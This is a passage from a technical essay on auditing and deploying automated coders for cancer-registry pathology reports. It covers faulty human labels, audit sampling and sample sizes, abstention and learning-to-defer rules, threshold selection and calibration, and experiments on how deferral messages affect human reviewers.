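At the Kentucky Cancer Registry, the human labels had the opposite fault, with too many reports labelled reportable. The blind review by Hands and colleagues was designed to include 300 reports labelled reportable and 300 labelled non-reportable. The registrars overturned 62 of the reportable labels and only one of the non-reportable ones, which lowered the share of reports labelled reportable from 0.500 to 0.398.

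Some of the 62 were not mistakes in the ordinary sense. A single specialist assigned the original labels, sorting reports quickly and aiming to keep anything that might be a cancer. The registrars in the review read each report in full and judged it on its own text. All six sampled "History of Cancer" reports changed from reportable to non-reportable, which looks more like a difference in the rules than repeated errors.

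The two initial readers read carefully but still disagreed on at least 28 of the 600 reports. One judged 247 reportable and the other judged 219. The one missed cancer was in a report that a person had filed under "No Cancer" although it contained the words "New diagnosis CML" (chronic myeloid leukaemia). One of the three registrars in the review also failed to mark it reportable, but the model trained on Kentucky's reports had flagged it correctly.

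That model did much worse on the 62 overturned labels. It had marked 61 of them as reportable, as the specialist had, so all 61 count as correct when the model is scored against the original labels.

On the full test set, the model flagged about 180,000 reports, and 85.8% of them had a reportable label. If about one label in five is wrong there too, only around 70% of the flagged reports were really reportable, and about three in ten of the reports sent to staff would be irrelevant. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but it shows how much more accurate software can look than it is when it has learned from faulty labels.

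### What "97% accurate" can mean

If coding software matches the human codes on 970 of 1,000 reports, and the human codes are wrong on 50 of the 1,000, the software's true accuracy could be anywhere from 92% to 98%.

In the best case, the person was wrong and the software was right on all 30 mismatches. The software then shares only the other 20 human errors, so its accuracy is 98%. In the worst case, the software is wrong on all 30 mismatches and repeats all 50 human errors, which makes 80 wrong codes and an accuracy of 92%. In general, if the human codes have an error rate *r* and the software disagrees with them at a rate *d*, the software's error rate lies between |*r* − *d*| and *r* + *d*.

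Its place in that range depends on the kind of mistakes people make. Software is unlikely to learn typing errors, because they follow no pattern, but it will learn habits, such as leaving out self-harm or keeping every report that mentions an old cancer. Collecting more reports that contain the same habit does not help.

Researchers often call human codes a gold standard. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating predictive coding and a user-centric interface*, used the term for registrars' codes at a hospital in Taiwan, and their system scored an F1 of 0.871 on lung cancer histology. That score measures how well the system reproduces the registrars' codes, and it would equal accuracy only if the registrars made no mistakes.

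### Which reports an audit has to include

A registry can measure its software's accuracy only by recoding some of the reports that the software coded alone. Suppose software codes 320 of 1,000 reports and gets 3% of them wrong, which is about ten errors. Auditors who check only the 680 reports that people handled will miss all ten. Because people handled the harder reports, the auditors may also wrongly conclude that people are less accurate than the software.

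An audit should therefore draw reports at random from every route: those the software coded with the highest confidence, those it coded with lower confidence, those it rejected as non-reportable, and those that people coded. SEER's existing quality-control sample covers only the reports the software coded with lower confidence. The registry can then weight each result by the number of reports on that route, much as CIHI weighted its charts. Reviewing suspicious reports instead, such as those where the hospital's codes disagree, will find more errors per hour but cannot give an error rate.

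Random sampling works poorly for rare cancers because it picks up few of them. If a tumour type makes up 1% of reports, a sample of 670 will contain about seven. A registry that wants to measure coding accuracy for such tumours has to sample them more heavily and correct for that in the overall figure.

The auditors should not know which route a report took, since knowing that the software was confident may influence them. One auditor is also not enough. If the software is wrong on 3% of 670 reports and the auditor on 5%, they will disagree on about 54 reports, and the auditor will be wrong on most of those. Another person can settle the disagreements by comparing both codes without knowing where each came from. This won't catch the reports on which the auditor and the software made the same mistake, which is a good reason to have two people recode every report independently, as Kentucky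 did.

The registry also has to decide whether auditors see only the pathology report or the whole record. With the report alone, they can check whether the software coded it correctly, but they need the whole record to check whether the registry's data are true. A code can match the report and still be wrong, for example when a later operation shows that the tumour was of a mixed type.

### How many reports it takes

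Say a registry has been told that its software has an error rate of 3%, and it wants to know if the real rate is as high as 5%. The usual formula for the number of reports to recode is:

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the claimed rate (0.03) and p₁ is the rate the registry wants to detect (0.05). The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test. The 0.84 gives 80% power, so the audit will detect a true rate of 5% four times out of five. The audit therefore needs (0.334 + 0.183)² ÷ 0.0004, or about 670 reports.

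In a sample of that size, the registry should expect about 20 errors if the claim is true and 34 if the rate is 5%. It would reject the claim if it found around 29 or more errors. Smaller differences require much larger samples, and telling 3% from 4% takes about 2,500 reports.

At the Scottish pace of seven to eight minutes a case, one person would take about 84 hours to recode 670 reports, and two independent auditors would take twice that in total. That is a significant amount of work for one registry but a modest amount for a national programme. By 2024, software alone had coded about 270,000 reports in SEER's registries, roughly 400 times the size of this sample. However, a sample of 670 gives only one overall estimate. A registry that wants an equally precise estimate for each route, or for each cancer site, needs about 670 reports for each.

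### No audit from before and after automation

None of these audits tracked reviewers' unaided accuracy before and after software took over part of their work. An unpublished audit may have done so, but even basic checks of the software seem scarce. Roman, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed registries in the United Kingdom and Europe in 2022 for *Automated data collection in cancer care*. Of the 23 that replied, 15 used automation, and 12 of those kept people involved to ensure data quality. The researchers knew of no published data validating the use of automation.

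Audits can be repeated over many years. *Administrative health data validity* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared hospital codes in Calgary with patients' charts from 2003, 2015 and 2022, using similar methods each time. *Improved accuracy of co-morbidity coding over time* (Januel, Luthi and colleagues, 2011) followed three Swiss hospitals from 1999 to 2003, after they had switched to ICD-10. Both studies measured the accuracy of the codes on file. Once software assigns some of those codes, their accuracy is no longer a measure of how well coders work without it.

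SEER's agreement studies come closer, because they test people directly and report results for each participant. A registry could give its reviewers a similar test without software output, before it introduces an automated coder and every year afterwards. This would need a larger sample than a check against a fixed claim, because both the earlier and later error rates are uncertain. Detecting a rise in reviewers' error rate from 10% to 15% takes about 690 recodes in each period, or around 35 each for 20 reviewers. The number is somewhat higher if a few weak coders make most of the mistakes.

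Measuring whether coders lose accuracy after automation requires testing them beforehand. Lucas and colleagues mention that the Mayo Clinic went from 34 manual coders to seven verifiers after it automated much of its diagnosis coding. If nobody tested those seven while they still coded by hand, a later test could not show whether their accuracy had fallen. Registries that already use automated coders have missed their best chance at such a baseline, but they can still test their staff before they next increase the share of coding that is automated.

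## Where should the line between software and reviewer be drawn?

Once a registry has measured how often its software and its reviewers are wrong, it can work out which of them should code a given report. The oldest method comes from Chow, who in 1957 studied machines that recognise characters. Such a machine can decline to name a smudged letter. Chow's rule sets a fixed penalty for declining, expressed as a fraction of the penalty for an error, and the machine should answer only if its chance of being wrong is no higher than that fraction. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, so the machine answers only when it is at least 80% sure.

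In a registry, a refusal costs a reviewer's time, and the reviewer may still get the code wrong. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, includes both costs in the rule. Applied to coding, it tells the registry to let the software code a report alone when

e × L ≤ c + r × L

Here e is the probability that the software is wrong on this report, r is the reviewer's error rate, L is the cost of a wrong code, and c is the cost of a review.

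### One worked case

Suppose a wrong code counts as a loss of 1, a review counts as a loss of 0.02, and reviewers err on 4% of reports. Sending a report to a reviewer then has an expected loss of 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06. If the software codes the report, the expected loss equals its probability of error, so the software should code every report on which that probability is at most 0.06. It should code the plain lung adenocarcinoma report, where its confidence is 0.98 and the expected loss is 0.02. The "favors adenocarcinoma" report goes to the reviewer because the software's confidence is only 0.61, which gives an expected loss of 0.39.

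A review cost of 0.02 means that a wrong code is 50 times as costly as a review. At seven to eight minutes a case, the registry would be valuing a wrong code at about six hours of a reviewer's time. Other assumptions move the line:

| Assumption | Highest error probability at which the software codes alone |
|---|---|
| The case above | 0.06 |
| A wrong code costs ten times as much | 0.042 |
| Reviewers err on 10% of reports | 0.12 |
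| A software error costs twice as much as a reviewer's error | 0.03 |

If software errors and reviewer errors are equally bad, the line never falls below the reviewer's own error rate, however serious a wrong code is, because a review has no value when the reviewer is no more accurate than the software. But there is a good argument for treating software errors as worse, because they do not average out as scattered human mistakes do.

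### Risk–coverage curves

Few registries could confidently put a number on the harm done by a wrong code. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, raise the same difficulty for self-driving cars and use a method that doesn't need such a number. They rank cases by the software's confidence and measure how the error rate changes as the software handles more of them. *Selective risk* is the error rate on the reports that the software codes alone, or one minus selective accuracy. The *risk–coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage for every confidence threshold.

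In *CAT*, Hengartner, Cuellar and colleagues (2018) drew an equivalent curve for an early model that assigned cancer sites to 22,571 reports from Louisiana. The first two columns below give three points on that curve. The third column, calculated from the first two, gives the error rate among only the reports added at each step.

| Share of reports the software codes, most confident first | Error rate on all of them | Error rate on the reports just added |
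|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 1% |
| 50% | 5% | about 8% |
| 100% | 24.6% | about 44% |

Chow's rule is applied to each report's own error probability, so it should be compared with the last column. With a line at 0.06, the software should stop somewhere between 20% and 50% coverage. A registry that required only 95% accuracy on average would go to 50%, because high accuracy on the very easy reports offsets the errors on the harder ones.

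An average target can also be too strict. Software that is wrong on 4% of reports and equally unsure about all of them would fail a 97% target at every threshold and code nothing. Under the costs above, it should code everything, since reviewers make just as many errors and also take time. According to *Using ensembles and distillation to optimize the deployment of deep learning models* (De Angeli, Gao and colleagues, 2022), the 97% standard for SEER's models reflects a consensus among registries about how much error they can tolerate. It does not come from a comparison with reviewers' errors.

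Hengartner and colleagues proved that if a registry can send only a fixed share of reports to people, it minimises the software's errors by sending those whose most likely code falls below a probability threshold. The software only estimates that probability, however, and some estimates rank reports much better than others. Geifman and El-Yaniv tried two confidence scores on the same image classifier. On the 60% of images with the highest confidence, the error rate was 10% with one score and more than 20% with the other.

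Raising the threshold does not always improve accuracy. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows that accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if no band of scores is more accurate than the scores above it. A registry can check this by plotting accuracy against the threshold for reports the model has not seen.

### Choosing a threshold that will hold up

To set each threshold, De Angeli and colleagues tried every value from 0.001 to 0.999 on validation data and took the lowest one at which accuracy reached 97%. This works well with a very large validation set. With a few thousand reports, some thresholds will reach 97% by luck, and taking the lowest one that passes makes it more likely that the chosen threshold is one of them.

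Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe a procedure that limits this risk. For a registry it would go as follows:

1. Set aside a random sample of recent reports that the model has not trained on, with codes that the registry trusts.
2. Before looking at any results, fix the highest acceptable error rate (say 3%), the acceptable chance of exceeding it (say 5%) and a list of thresholds from strictest to most lenient.
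3. At the strictest threshold, count the reports that clear it, n, and the wrong codes among them, k.
4. Calculate the probability p of finding k or fewer errors in n reports if the true error rate were exactly 3%. This is the sum of C(n, j) × 0.03ʲ × 0.97ⁿ⁻ʲ for j from 0 to k, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reports from n.
5. If p is 0.05 or less, accept the threshold and test the next one. Otherwise stop and use the last threshold accepted.

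Here is an invented example with a sample of 4,000 reports:

| Threshold | Reports that clear it | Wrong codes | Observed error rate | p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 800 | 10 | 1.25% | 0.001 | Accept |
| 0.97 | 1,200 | 24 | 2.0% | 0.02 | Accept |
| 0.95 | 1,500 | 39 | 2.6% | 0.20 | Stop |

The registry uses 0.97. The lower threshold also had an error rate below 3% in the sample, but a true error rate of 3% would produce a result that good one time in five. Using the higher threshold reduces coverage by 300 of the 4,000 reports, or 7.5 percentage points. The guarantee depends on stopping at the first failure. The registry can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one on its list passes by luck, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

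Geifman and El-Yaniv use a different search with the same kind of guarantee. On a standard set of small photographs, they asked for an error rate of at most 3%, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding it. Their classifier kept 89.7% of new images and was wrong on 2.6% of those it kept.

The guarantee assumes that future reports will resemble those in the sample and that the sampled reports are independent. Several reports on the same tumour are not independent. Any difference between the software's code and the reference code also counts as an error, so mistakes in the reference codes distort the error count.

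### What calibration adds

The procedure above needs confidence scores only to put reports in roughly the right order. Chow's rule needs the scores to be true probabilities, because it compares the software's chance of error with a number such as 0.06. Scores are *calibrated* if they match how often the software is right, so that 94% of the codes with a score of 0.94 are correct.

Neural networks are often overconfident, as *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* notes in its review of earlier work. Suppose codes with a score of 0.94 are right only 88% of the time. A registry that applied Chow's rule to the raw scores would then let the software assign codes with a 12% chance of error, twice the 6% it intended.

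With calibrated scores, even a registry that uses an average target can move the line when costs change without repeating the search, and can estimate how many errors it is accepting by adding up the error probabilities. Lonkar adds that calibration has to hold for whatever unit the organisation acts on. A registry that accepts whole reports needs the probability that the whole report is right, which five well-calibrated field scores do not provide by themselves.

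### A classifier that learns when to abstain

The SEER model that Dhaubhadel and colleagues tested in 2025 is a *deep abstaining classifier*, which treats "abstain" as one more possible answer in each field. No training report carries that label, so the model has to learn when to use it from the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. For one field of one report, the loss is

(1 − a) × [−log(p ÷ (1 − a))] + α × log(1 ÷ (1 − a))

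where a is the probability that the model gives to abstaining and p is the probability it gives to the correct code. The first part is the usual penalty for a poor answer, and it shrinks as a grows. The second part is a charge for abstaining, and α sets its size.

Suppose the model gives the correct code for a confusing report a probability of only 0.2. Its loss is 1.61 if it does not abstain. If it moves 80% of its probability to "abstain" and α is 0.5, the loss falls to 0.322 + 0.805 = 1.127, so training pushes the model towards abstaining. On an easy report, where the correct code has a probability of 0.95, the same move would raise the loss from 0.05 to 0.81. The penalty α therefore works much like Chow's fixed penalty for refusal.

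The researchers adjusted α during training until each field was between 97% and 98% accurate on the reports it kept. Unlike the five steps above, this procedure does not limit the chance of missing the target, although the researchers describe the result as a statistical guarantee.

A model that always answered was 78.6% accurate on histology. A model that could abstain was 97.5% accurate on the reports it answered, but it answered only 22% of them. For subsite it abstained on 72% of reports, but for site and for laterality it abstained on only about a fifth.

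An earlier experiment suggests that training a model to abstain does not make its codes more accurate. *Why I'm not Answering* (Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues, 2020) compared an abstaining model with an ordinary one on the reports that the abstaining model had kept, and both were right about histology roughly 90% of the time. The benefit came from picking out the reliable reports, which a threshold on an ordinary model's score can also do.

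*Deep learning uncertainty quantification for clinical text classification* (Peluso, Danciu and colleagues, 2024) tested several ways of choosing, after a model is trained, which reports it should abstain on. On data like the training data, all of them reached the target accuracy on every field with fewer abstentions than the deep abstaining classifier. A registry using these methods could also change its target without retraining the model.

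De Angeli and colleagues improved the scores themselves. They trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting points and averaged the predictions. Where the predictions differ, the averaged score is lower, so fewer wrong codes get high scores. They also trained a single "student" network to imitate the average, because registries have limited computing power. They tuned every model to 97% accuracy on data from five registries and tested it on a sixth.

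| Model | Reports kept for histology | Accuracy on those reports |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 23.9% | 95.1% |
| Student network | 27.2% | 95.8% |
| Average of 1,000 networks | 34.2% | 95.8% |

At the sixth registry, the student coded the histology of 14,710 more reports than the ordinary network did. The researchers estimate that reading a report takes two minutes, so those extra reports amount to about 490 hours of work. However, all three models missed the 97% target because the new registry's reports differed from the old ones.

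Abstention reduces coverage less when there are few possible answers. *Large-scale deep learning for metastasis detection in pathology reports* (Krawczuk, Fox and colleagues, 2025) is the full study behind the results on cancer spread that Hanson had presented. The study sorted 60,471 reports from four registries into three groups: the cancer had spread, it had not, or the report did not make this clear. Recall, the share of cases that a model correctly identifies, rose from 0.894 to 0.969 when the model kept 72.9% of reports and abstained on the rest.

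The higher figure leaves out the reports on which the model abstained. According to Hanson's slides, the model abstained on 48% of reports that described spread. If recall on the rest was about 0.97, the software found only about half of all such reports by itself, and reviewers had to find the others. This is a reasonable division of labour, but a registry that read 0.969 as the share of spreading cancers found automatically would greatly overestimate what the software had done.

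### Accurate fields, inaccurate reports

If five fields are each 97% accurate, between 85% and 97% of reports are correct in all five. The share is 85% (100% − 5 × 3%) if no report has more than one error, and 97% if the errors all fall on the same reports. A registry cannot work out the share from the field accuracies alone.

Software that can abstain can be highly accurate on the reports it answers in full. Dhaubhadel and colleagues found an overall accuracy of 97.5% on the 13% of reports for which the 2025 model answered all five fields. Those were presumably the clearest reports.

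The loss then appears as lower coverage. In the 2020 study, the model abstained on 24% of reports for site, 39% for histology, 44% for laterality and none for behaviour. If these abstentions had overlapped as much as possible, the model would have answered all four fields on 56% of reports. They often fell on different reports, so it answered all four on only 33%. SEER*DMS requires the same four fields before it codes a report in its second tier.

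A registry can avoid the problem by applying its target to whole reports. It would count a report as wrong if any field is wrong, then run the five-step procedure on that count. A cruder alternative is to set a stricter target for each field. Each of the five fields would need to be 99.4% accurate to guarantee that at least 97% of reports are entirely correct.

### Rare cancers behind a good average

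Dhaubhadel and colleagues' breast cancer results show that a good average can hide many errors in one group of reports. Their 2025 data included about 51,000 breast cancer reports with a histology other than plain ductal or lobular carcinoma. The model tuned to 97% coded about 1,500 of these and abstained on the rest. The paper's figures imply that it got at most a few dozen of the 1,500 right and coded almost all the others as ductal carcinoma.

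Even so, the model was right on about 98% of the breast cancer reports it coded. About 77,000 of those 81,000 reports were ductal carcinomas, and it made hardly any mistakes on them. A few of the apparent errors may be correct readings of a single report, since registrars sometimes take the histology from other documents. But a researcher who used the model's codes to count mixed or unusual breast cancers would find almost none.

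Setting a separate target for each cancer type would reveal the problem if there were enough reports of each. Lonkar gives the formula for the most favourable case, a sample with no errors. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3%, a registry needs 99 reports of that type, all coded correctly (log(0.05) ÷ log(0.97), rounded up). In De Angeli and colleagues' data, 127 of the 639 histology codes had fewer than ten reports each.

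The cautious response is to keep the software from assigning any code for which it had too few training examples. Hengartner and colleagues tried this with cancer sites. Their model could then code about 30% of reports at better than 99% accuracy, compared with about 20% before. But a registry can apply this rule only to the code that the software proposes, so a rare breast cancer that the software codes as ductal carcinoma will still get through. To find it, a person has to recode some of the reports that the software confidently coded as common cancers.

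### When the reports change

A threshold can also stop working when the reports change. De Angeli and colleagues tested this by choosing as their sixth registry the one where an earlier model had lost the most accuracy. The ordinary network's accuracy there fell below the 97% target on everything except behaviour. Its histology accuracy was 95.1%, which over the roughly 105,000 reports it coded would mean about 5,100 wrong histology codes instead of the expected 3,200.

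A model may abstain more often on unfamiliar reports, but this does not fully protect the registry from errors. When the 2020 abstaining model moved from Louisiana and Kentucky to Utah and New Jersey, it abstained from coding histology on 47% of reports, up from 39%. Accuracy on the reports it did code still fell from 90.3% to 87.9%.

Changes over time can even destroy the ranking that a threshold depends on. Doku tested film recommendations on data from a later period than the model's training data. One confidence score, based on how many past ratings the system had, worked no better than abstaining at random. Film ratings are very different from pathology reports, but the same problem could plausibly occur in a registry. A model trained on thousands of reports in an old format may keep giving high confidence scores after the laboratory changes the format or the coding rules change.

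De Angeli and colleagues suggest setting a higher target to allow for such losses, which helps if a registry knows roughly how large the loss will be. Repeating the five steps on the registry's own recent reports is safer, and the registry should do this after any change in the model, the coding rules or its text extraction.

### Learning to defer

The analysis so far assumes that the reviewer has the same error rate on every report, but a reviewer may be excellent on some reports and no better than the software on others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that often misses melanomas without pigment. A model that abstains when uncertain would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor misses them even more often, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

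*Learning to defer* is an alternative to abstention. An abstaining model incurs the same penalty each time it declines to decide a case. In learning to defer, the penalty depends on the person's loss, a measure of how badly they do on that case. If the person's loss is the same on every case, the two methods are equivalent, so abstention is a special case of deferral. In tests with simulated decision-makers, deferring models made the combined system of model and person more accurate, fairer or both.

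Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, extended the idea to problems with many possible answers, such as histology codes. Let x be the report, y the correct code, h(x) the software's code and m the reviewer's code. Let r(x) be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it does not. The loss to minimise is the expected value of

(1 − r(x)) × [h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) × [m ≠ y]

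where each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. The system pays for the software's mistakes on the reports it keeps and for the reviewer's mistakes on the others. The best it can do is give each report to whichever of the two is likelier to be right. It should therefore defer when

P(m = y | x) ≥ the highest value of P(y = k | x) over all codes k

The left side is the probability that the reviewer is right on this report, and the right side is the probability that the software's best guess is right. The table compares this rule with a fixed threshold of 0.94 on four invented reports.

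| Report | Software's chance of being right | Reviewer's chance of being right | Fixed threshold | Deferral rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lung adenocarcinoma | 0.98 | 0.97 | Software | Software |
| "Favors adenocarcinoma", oncologist's notes on file | 0.61 | 0.93 | Reviewer | Reviewer |
| Biopsy almost too small to classify | 0.55 | 0.50 | Reviewer | Software |
| Ductal carcinoma, later operation on file | 0.95 | 0.99 | Software | Reviewer |

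The rules give different answers for the last two reports. Reviewing the tiny biopsy would take time and gain nothing. On the ductal carcinoma, the software's confidence is high, but the reviewer can see from the later operation whether the tumour was of a mixed type. If the effort of a review counts as much as a 0.02 chance of error, the system should defer only when the reviewer's advantage is larger than 0.02. The last report qualifies, with an advantage of 0.04. This is Chow's rule, except that the reviewer's error rate varies from report to report.

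### How software learns the deferral rule

A neural network cannot learn directly from a loss that jumps between 0 and 1, because small adjustments usually leave it unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a smooth one. Their model gives a share of its confidence to each code and to an extra option, "defer", and the shares add up to 1. For each training report the loss is

−log(share of the correct code) − [m = y] × log(share of "defer")

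The second term counts only when the reviewer was right, so the model learns to defer more often on the kinds of report that reviewers code well. If q is the reviewer's chance of being right and pₖ is the probability of code k, the loss is lowest when each code gets a share of pₖ ÷ (1 + q) and "defer" gets q ÷ (1 + q). "Defer" then has the largest share exactly when q is larger than every pₖ, which is the optimal rule. For the "favors" report, the shares are 0.48 for "defer" and 0.32 for adenocarcinoma.

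That result assumes plenty of data and a model flexible enough to learn the best division of work between software and person. Later work found weaknesses. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) explains that when a model has limited flexibility, training may fail to find an error-free division even when the model could represent one. Verma and Nalisnick proposed a different loss in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) to get more trustworthy estimates of how often the person is right.

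A more basic obstacle for registries is that the method needs two codes for each training report, the reviewer's and the correct one. Most registries have only the code that a registrar assigned, and they treat it as correct. If they used it as both codes, the reviewer would appear to be right every time and the system would learn to defer every report. They need reports that reviewers have coded independently and for which other experts have then decided the correct code, as in Kentucky's review of 600 reports. Madras and colleagues point out that the data can come from many people, so registries could pool theirs. A rule learned from pooled data would suit an average reviewer but might be wrong for any particular one.

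### When there are not enough reviewers

Any of these rules may send reviewers more reports than they can handle. Lonkar therefore adds a limit on the share of cases that go to review, or on total reviewer hours. If every review takes equally long, the registry should rank reports by the reviewer's advantage over the software and work down the list until the hours run out. A reviewer with time for only one report in the table above should take "favors adenocarcinoma", where the advantage is 0.32, rather than the ductal carcinoma. If reviews differ in length, the registry should rank reports by the advantage per minute of review.

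The share of reports the software must handle depends heavily on the estimate of review time. One reviewer working 40 hours a week can code 320 reports at seven and a half minutes each, but could read 1,200 at two minutes each. If the registry receives 1,000 reports a week, the software has to handle at least 68% of them if review takes seven and a half minutes, and none if it takes two.

SEER covered about 30% of American cancer cases at the time. Hengartner and colleagues estimated that the same staff could cover the whole country only if the software passed no more than 30% of reports to them. Their own model was not accurate enough for that. If its error rate rose steadily as its confidence fell, coding the other 70% of reports would have meant an error rate between 6% and 16%.

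Sometimes no threshold meets both the accuracy target and the limit on workload. In that case, Lonkar argues, the system does not qualify to work unsupervised, and nobody should loosen the target after seeing the test results. The registry can hire reviewers, wait for a better model or let reports queue. Queues lengthen reporting delays, so registries that are trying to cut those delays will be under strong pressure to loosen the target.

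### A reviewer who never changes

These classical rules treat the reviewer's accuracy as fixed. In the worked case, it is 96% whether the reviewer codes 50 reports a week or five. Learning to defer lets accuracy vary between reports but not over time. Madras and colleagues describe the human decision-maker as a "fixed, unknown black-box", and Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) say in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most later work makes the same assumption.

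The calculation therefore includes only the time a review takes and the chance that it corrects that one report, and leaves out any practice the reviewer gains. If the software has a 1% chance of error on a plain adenocarcinoma, the rule in the worked case will never send one to a reviewer, even if reviewers need to see some to stay accurate on the harder reports. If the reviewers' error rate rose from 4% to 8%, the line would move from 0.06 to 0.10, so they would get even fewer reports to code.

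## What should reviewers see?

Every rule for dividing work between software and people needs an estimate of how often the reviewer is right, which depends partly on what the screen shows. The reviewer may first see an empty field, a list of the software's guesses, or a message that the software has declined to answer. In experiments, people make different mistakes in each situation.

### The SEER screen

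When the automated coder's confidence is too low to code a report, SEER*DMS opens a manual task called Path Screening. According to SEER's manual, the reviewer sees the text of the report with keywords highlighted and, for each field, up to three candidate codes, highest-scoring first. In the manual's example, the candidates for site are C341, C343 and C349 (upper lobe, lower lobe, and lung with no part specified). The reviewer clicks a candidate to accept it, or looks up a different code and enters it. If one specimen has several reports, the reviewer can see up to five together, with differing passages shown in yellow.

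Each candidate has a score, but SEER warns that it is not a probability. The scores only rank the candidates, so a reviewer can't tell from them whether C341 was a near-certain match or one of three poor guesses. SEER also warns that all three candidates may be wrong and that a person has to read the report.

That warning matters because the software was unsure of at least one field in the report, so its guesses are likely to be worse here than on the reports it coded alone. As a rough estimate, the histology results of Dhaubhadel and colleagues imply that a model made to answer every time would be right on about 73% of the reports that the abstaining model declined to code. A reviewer who always clicked the top candidate would then get more than one histology code in four wrong. But the reviewer could still learn that clicking usually works, and it takes less effort than looking up a code.

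A ranked list of codes might help only one of the three reviewers who approved 8140 for the "favors adenocarcinoma" report. Ben tends to accept whatever code he is shown, and 8140 would probably be at the top of the list. But he knows the rule, so seeing 8046 second might prompt him to compare the two. Anna has forgotten the rule, and two codes without an explanation won't remind her of it. Carla would still need the oncologist's notes.

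The same screen causes a different problem for quality control. SEER*DMS sends a random sample of the reports in its second confidence tier to manual screening, and the manual doesn't describe a separate display for them. If reviewers see the software's candidates on those reports too, the sample isn't a blind check and will probably make the software look more accurate than it is.

### Telling people that the software has declined

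A registry could instead hide the doubtful guesses and tell the reviewer that the software has no answer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 259 hospital clinicians. They decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe shortness of breath. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Each has its own treatment, and a patient may have any combination of the three, so each case required three decisions.

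The researchers prepared 45 cases from real patients, whose diagnoses at least four physicians had settled by reviewing the records. Each clinician treated nine of these patients in an online survey. The first three cases came without AI. On the other six, 125 clinicians saw an AI model's score for every condition. The remaining 134 saw the same scores, except that where a score was likely to mislead them, they saw the message "the model defers to you" instead. Beforehand, they had to confirm that this message could appear whether or not the model had predicted the condition.

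The table covers only the decisions on which the model's prediction was usually wrong.

| What clinicians saw | Treatment accuracy | Needed treatments they left out (false negatives) | Unneeded treatments they gave (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The model's predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Seeing the wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, which is automation bias. Hiding them recovered five of those points. The remaining gap, between 55% and 62%, was not statistically significant, but the rise in false negatives from 31% to 42% was. Hiding the predictions eliminated nearly all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra failures to treat. That is a poor tradeoff in this condition, because leaving a patient untreated may do more harm than giving an unnecessary drug.

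Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have read the deferral as a "no" despite the instructions, or the conditions that still had scores may have come to mind more easily than the one without. The clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale, against 1.17 without AI). False negatives rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool at work, but by only two among those who had. Familiarity may therefore solve the problem, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference.

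The experiment favored deferral in one respect, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. A working system has to rely on something like a confidence score, so it would hide more correct predictions and show more wrong ones. On the other hand, the cases without AI always came first, so some of the change could be due to fatigue. Clinicians may also take more care with real patients than in a 20-minute survey.

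Even so, the result undermines the usual way of evaluating these systems. Researchers typically collect answers that people gave without AI, then insert those answers wherever the software abstains. This assumes that people answer the same way when they know the software has abstained as they do without it. In Michigan, that method would have predicted a false negative rate of 31% on the deferred decisions, but the actual rate was 42%. The learning-to-defer methods of Madras, Mozannar and their colleagues can make the same error if the human answers in their training data come from people working without AI. To measure its reviewers' accuracy on deferred reports, a registry has to test them on the screen they will use.

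In cancer coding, unlike treatment, every field needs an answer, so a reviewer cannot leave out the histology. The closest a reviewer can come to an omission is marking a report that describes a cancer as non-reportable. Hospital coding is more vulnerable to omissions. If software lists high blood pressure and diabetes but withholds a doubtful code for self-harm, a coder may treat the list as complete. Danish hospital staff already seem to leave out about two in three self-harm codes without any such list.

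### When a deferral message helps

In an earlier experiment, people were significantly more accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred but were not shown its prediction. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) asked participants whether an animal was present in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, about seven in ten of which contain no animal. Each participant judged 80 photographs on which the AI had deferred, 20 under each of four conditions: no message, a note that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, or both.

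The predictions had little chance of helping, because the researchers had balanced the photographs so that the AI was right on only half of them. A candidate code that is right 73% of the time is informative, so this result doesn't show that registries should always hide it. The deferral note did help, and people may have taken it as a sign that the photograph was hard and deserved a closer look.

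The two experiments are compatible. The Serengeti task had a single question, so a deferral left the whole decision to the person. In Michigan the model answered some questions about a patient and skipped others, and clinicians seem to have taken the gaps to mean that nothing was wrong. A registry that shows high-confidence codes for site and laterality but withholds the histology is closer to the Michigan design. It should at least label the empty field as undecided and require an entry. It should also test the label's wording, since *The message matters* found that changing the text of a yes-or-no software recommendation affected how well people detected rare cancers.

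### Making people answer first

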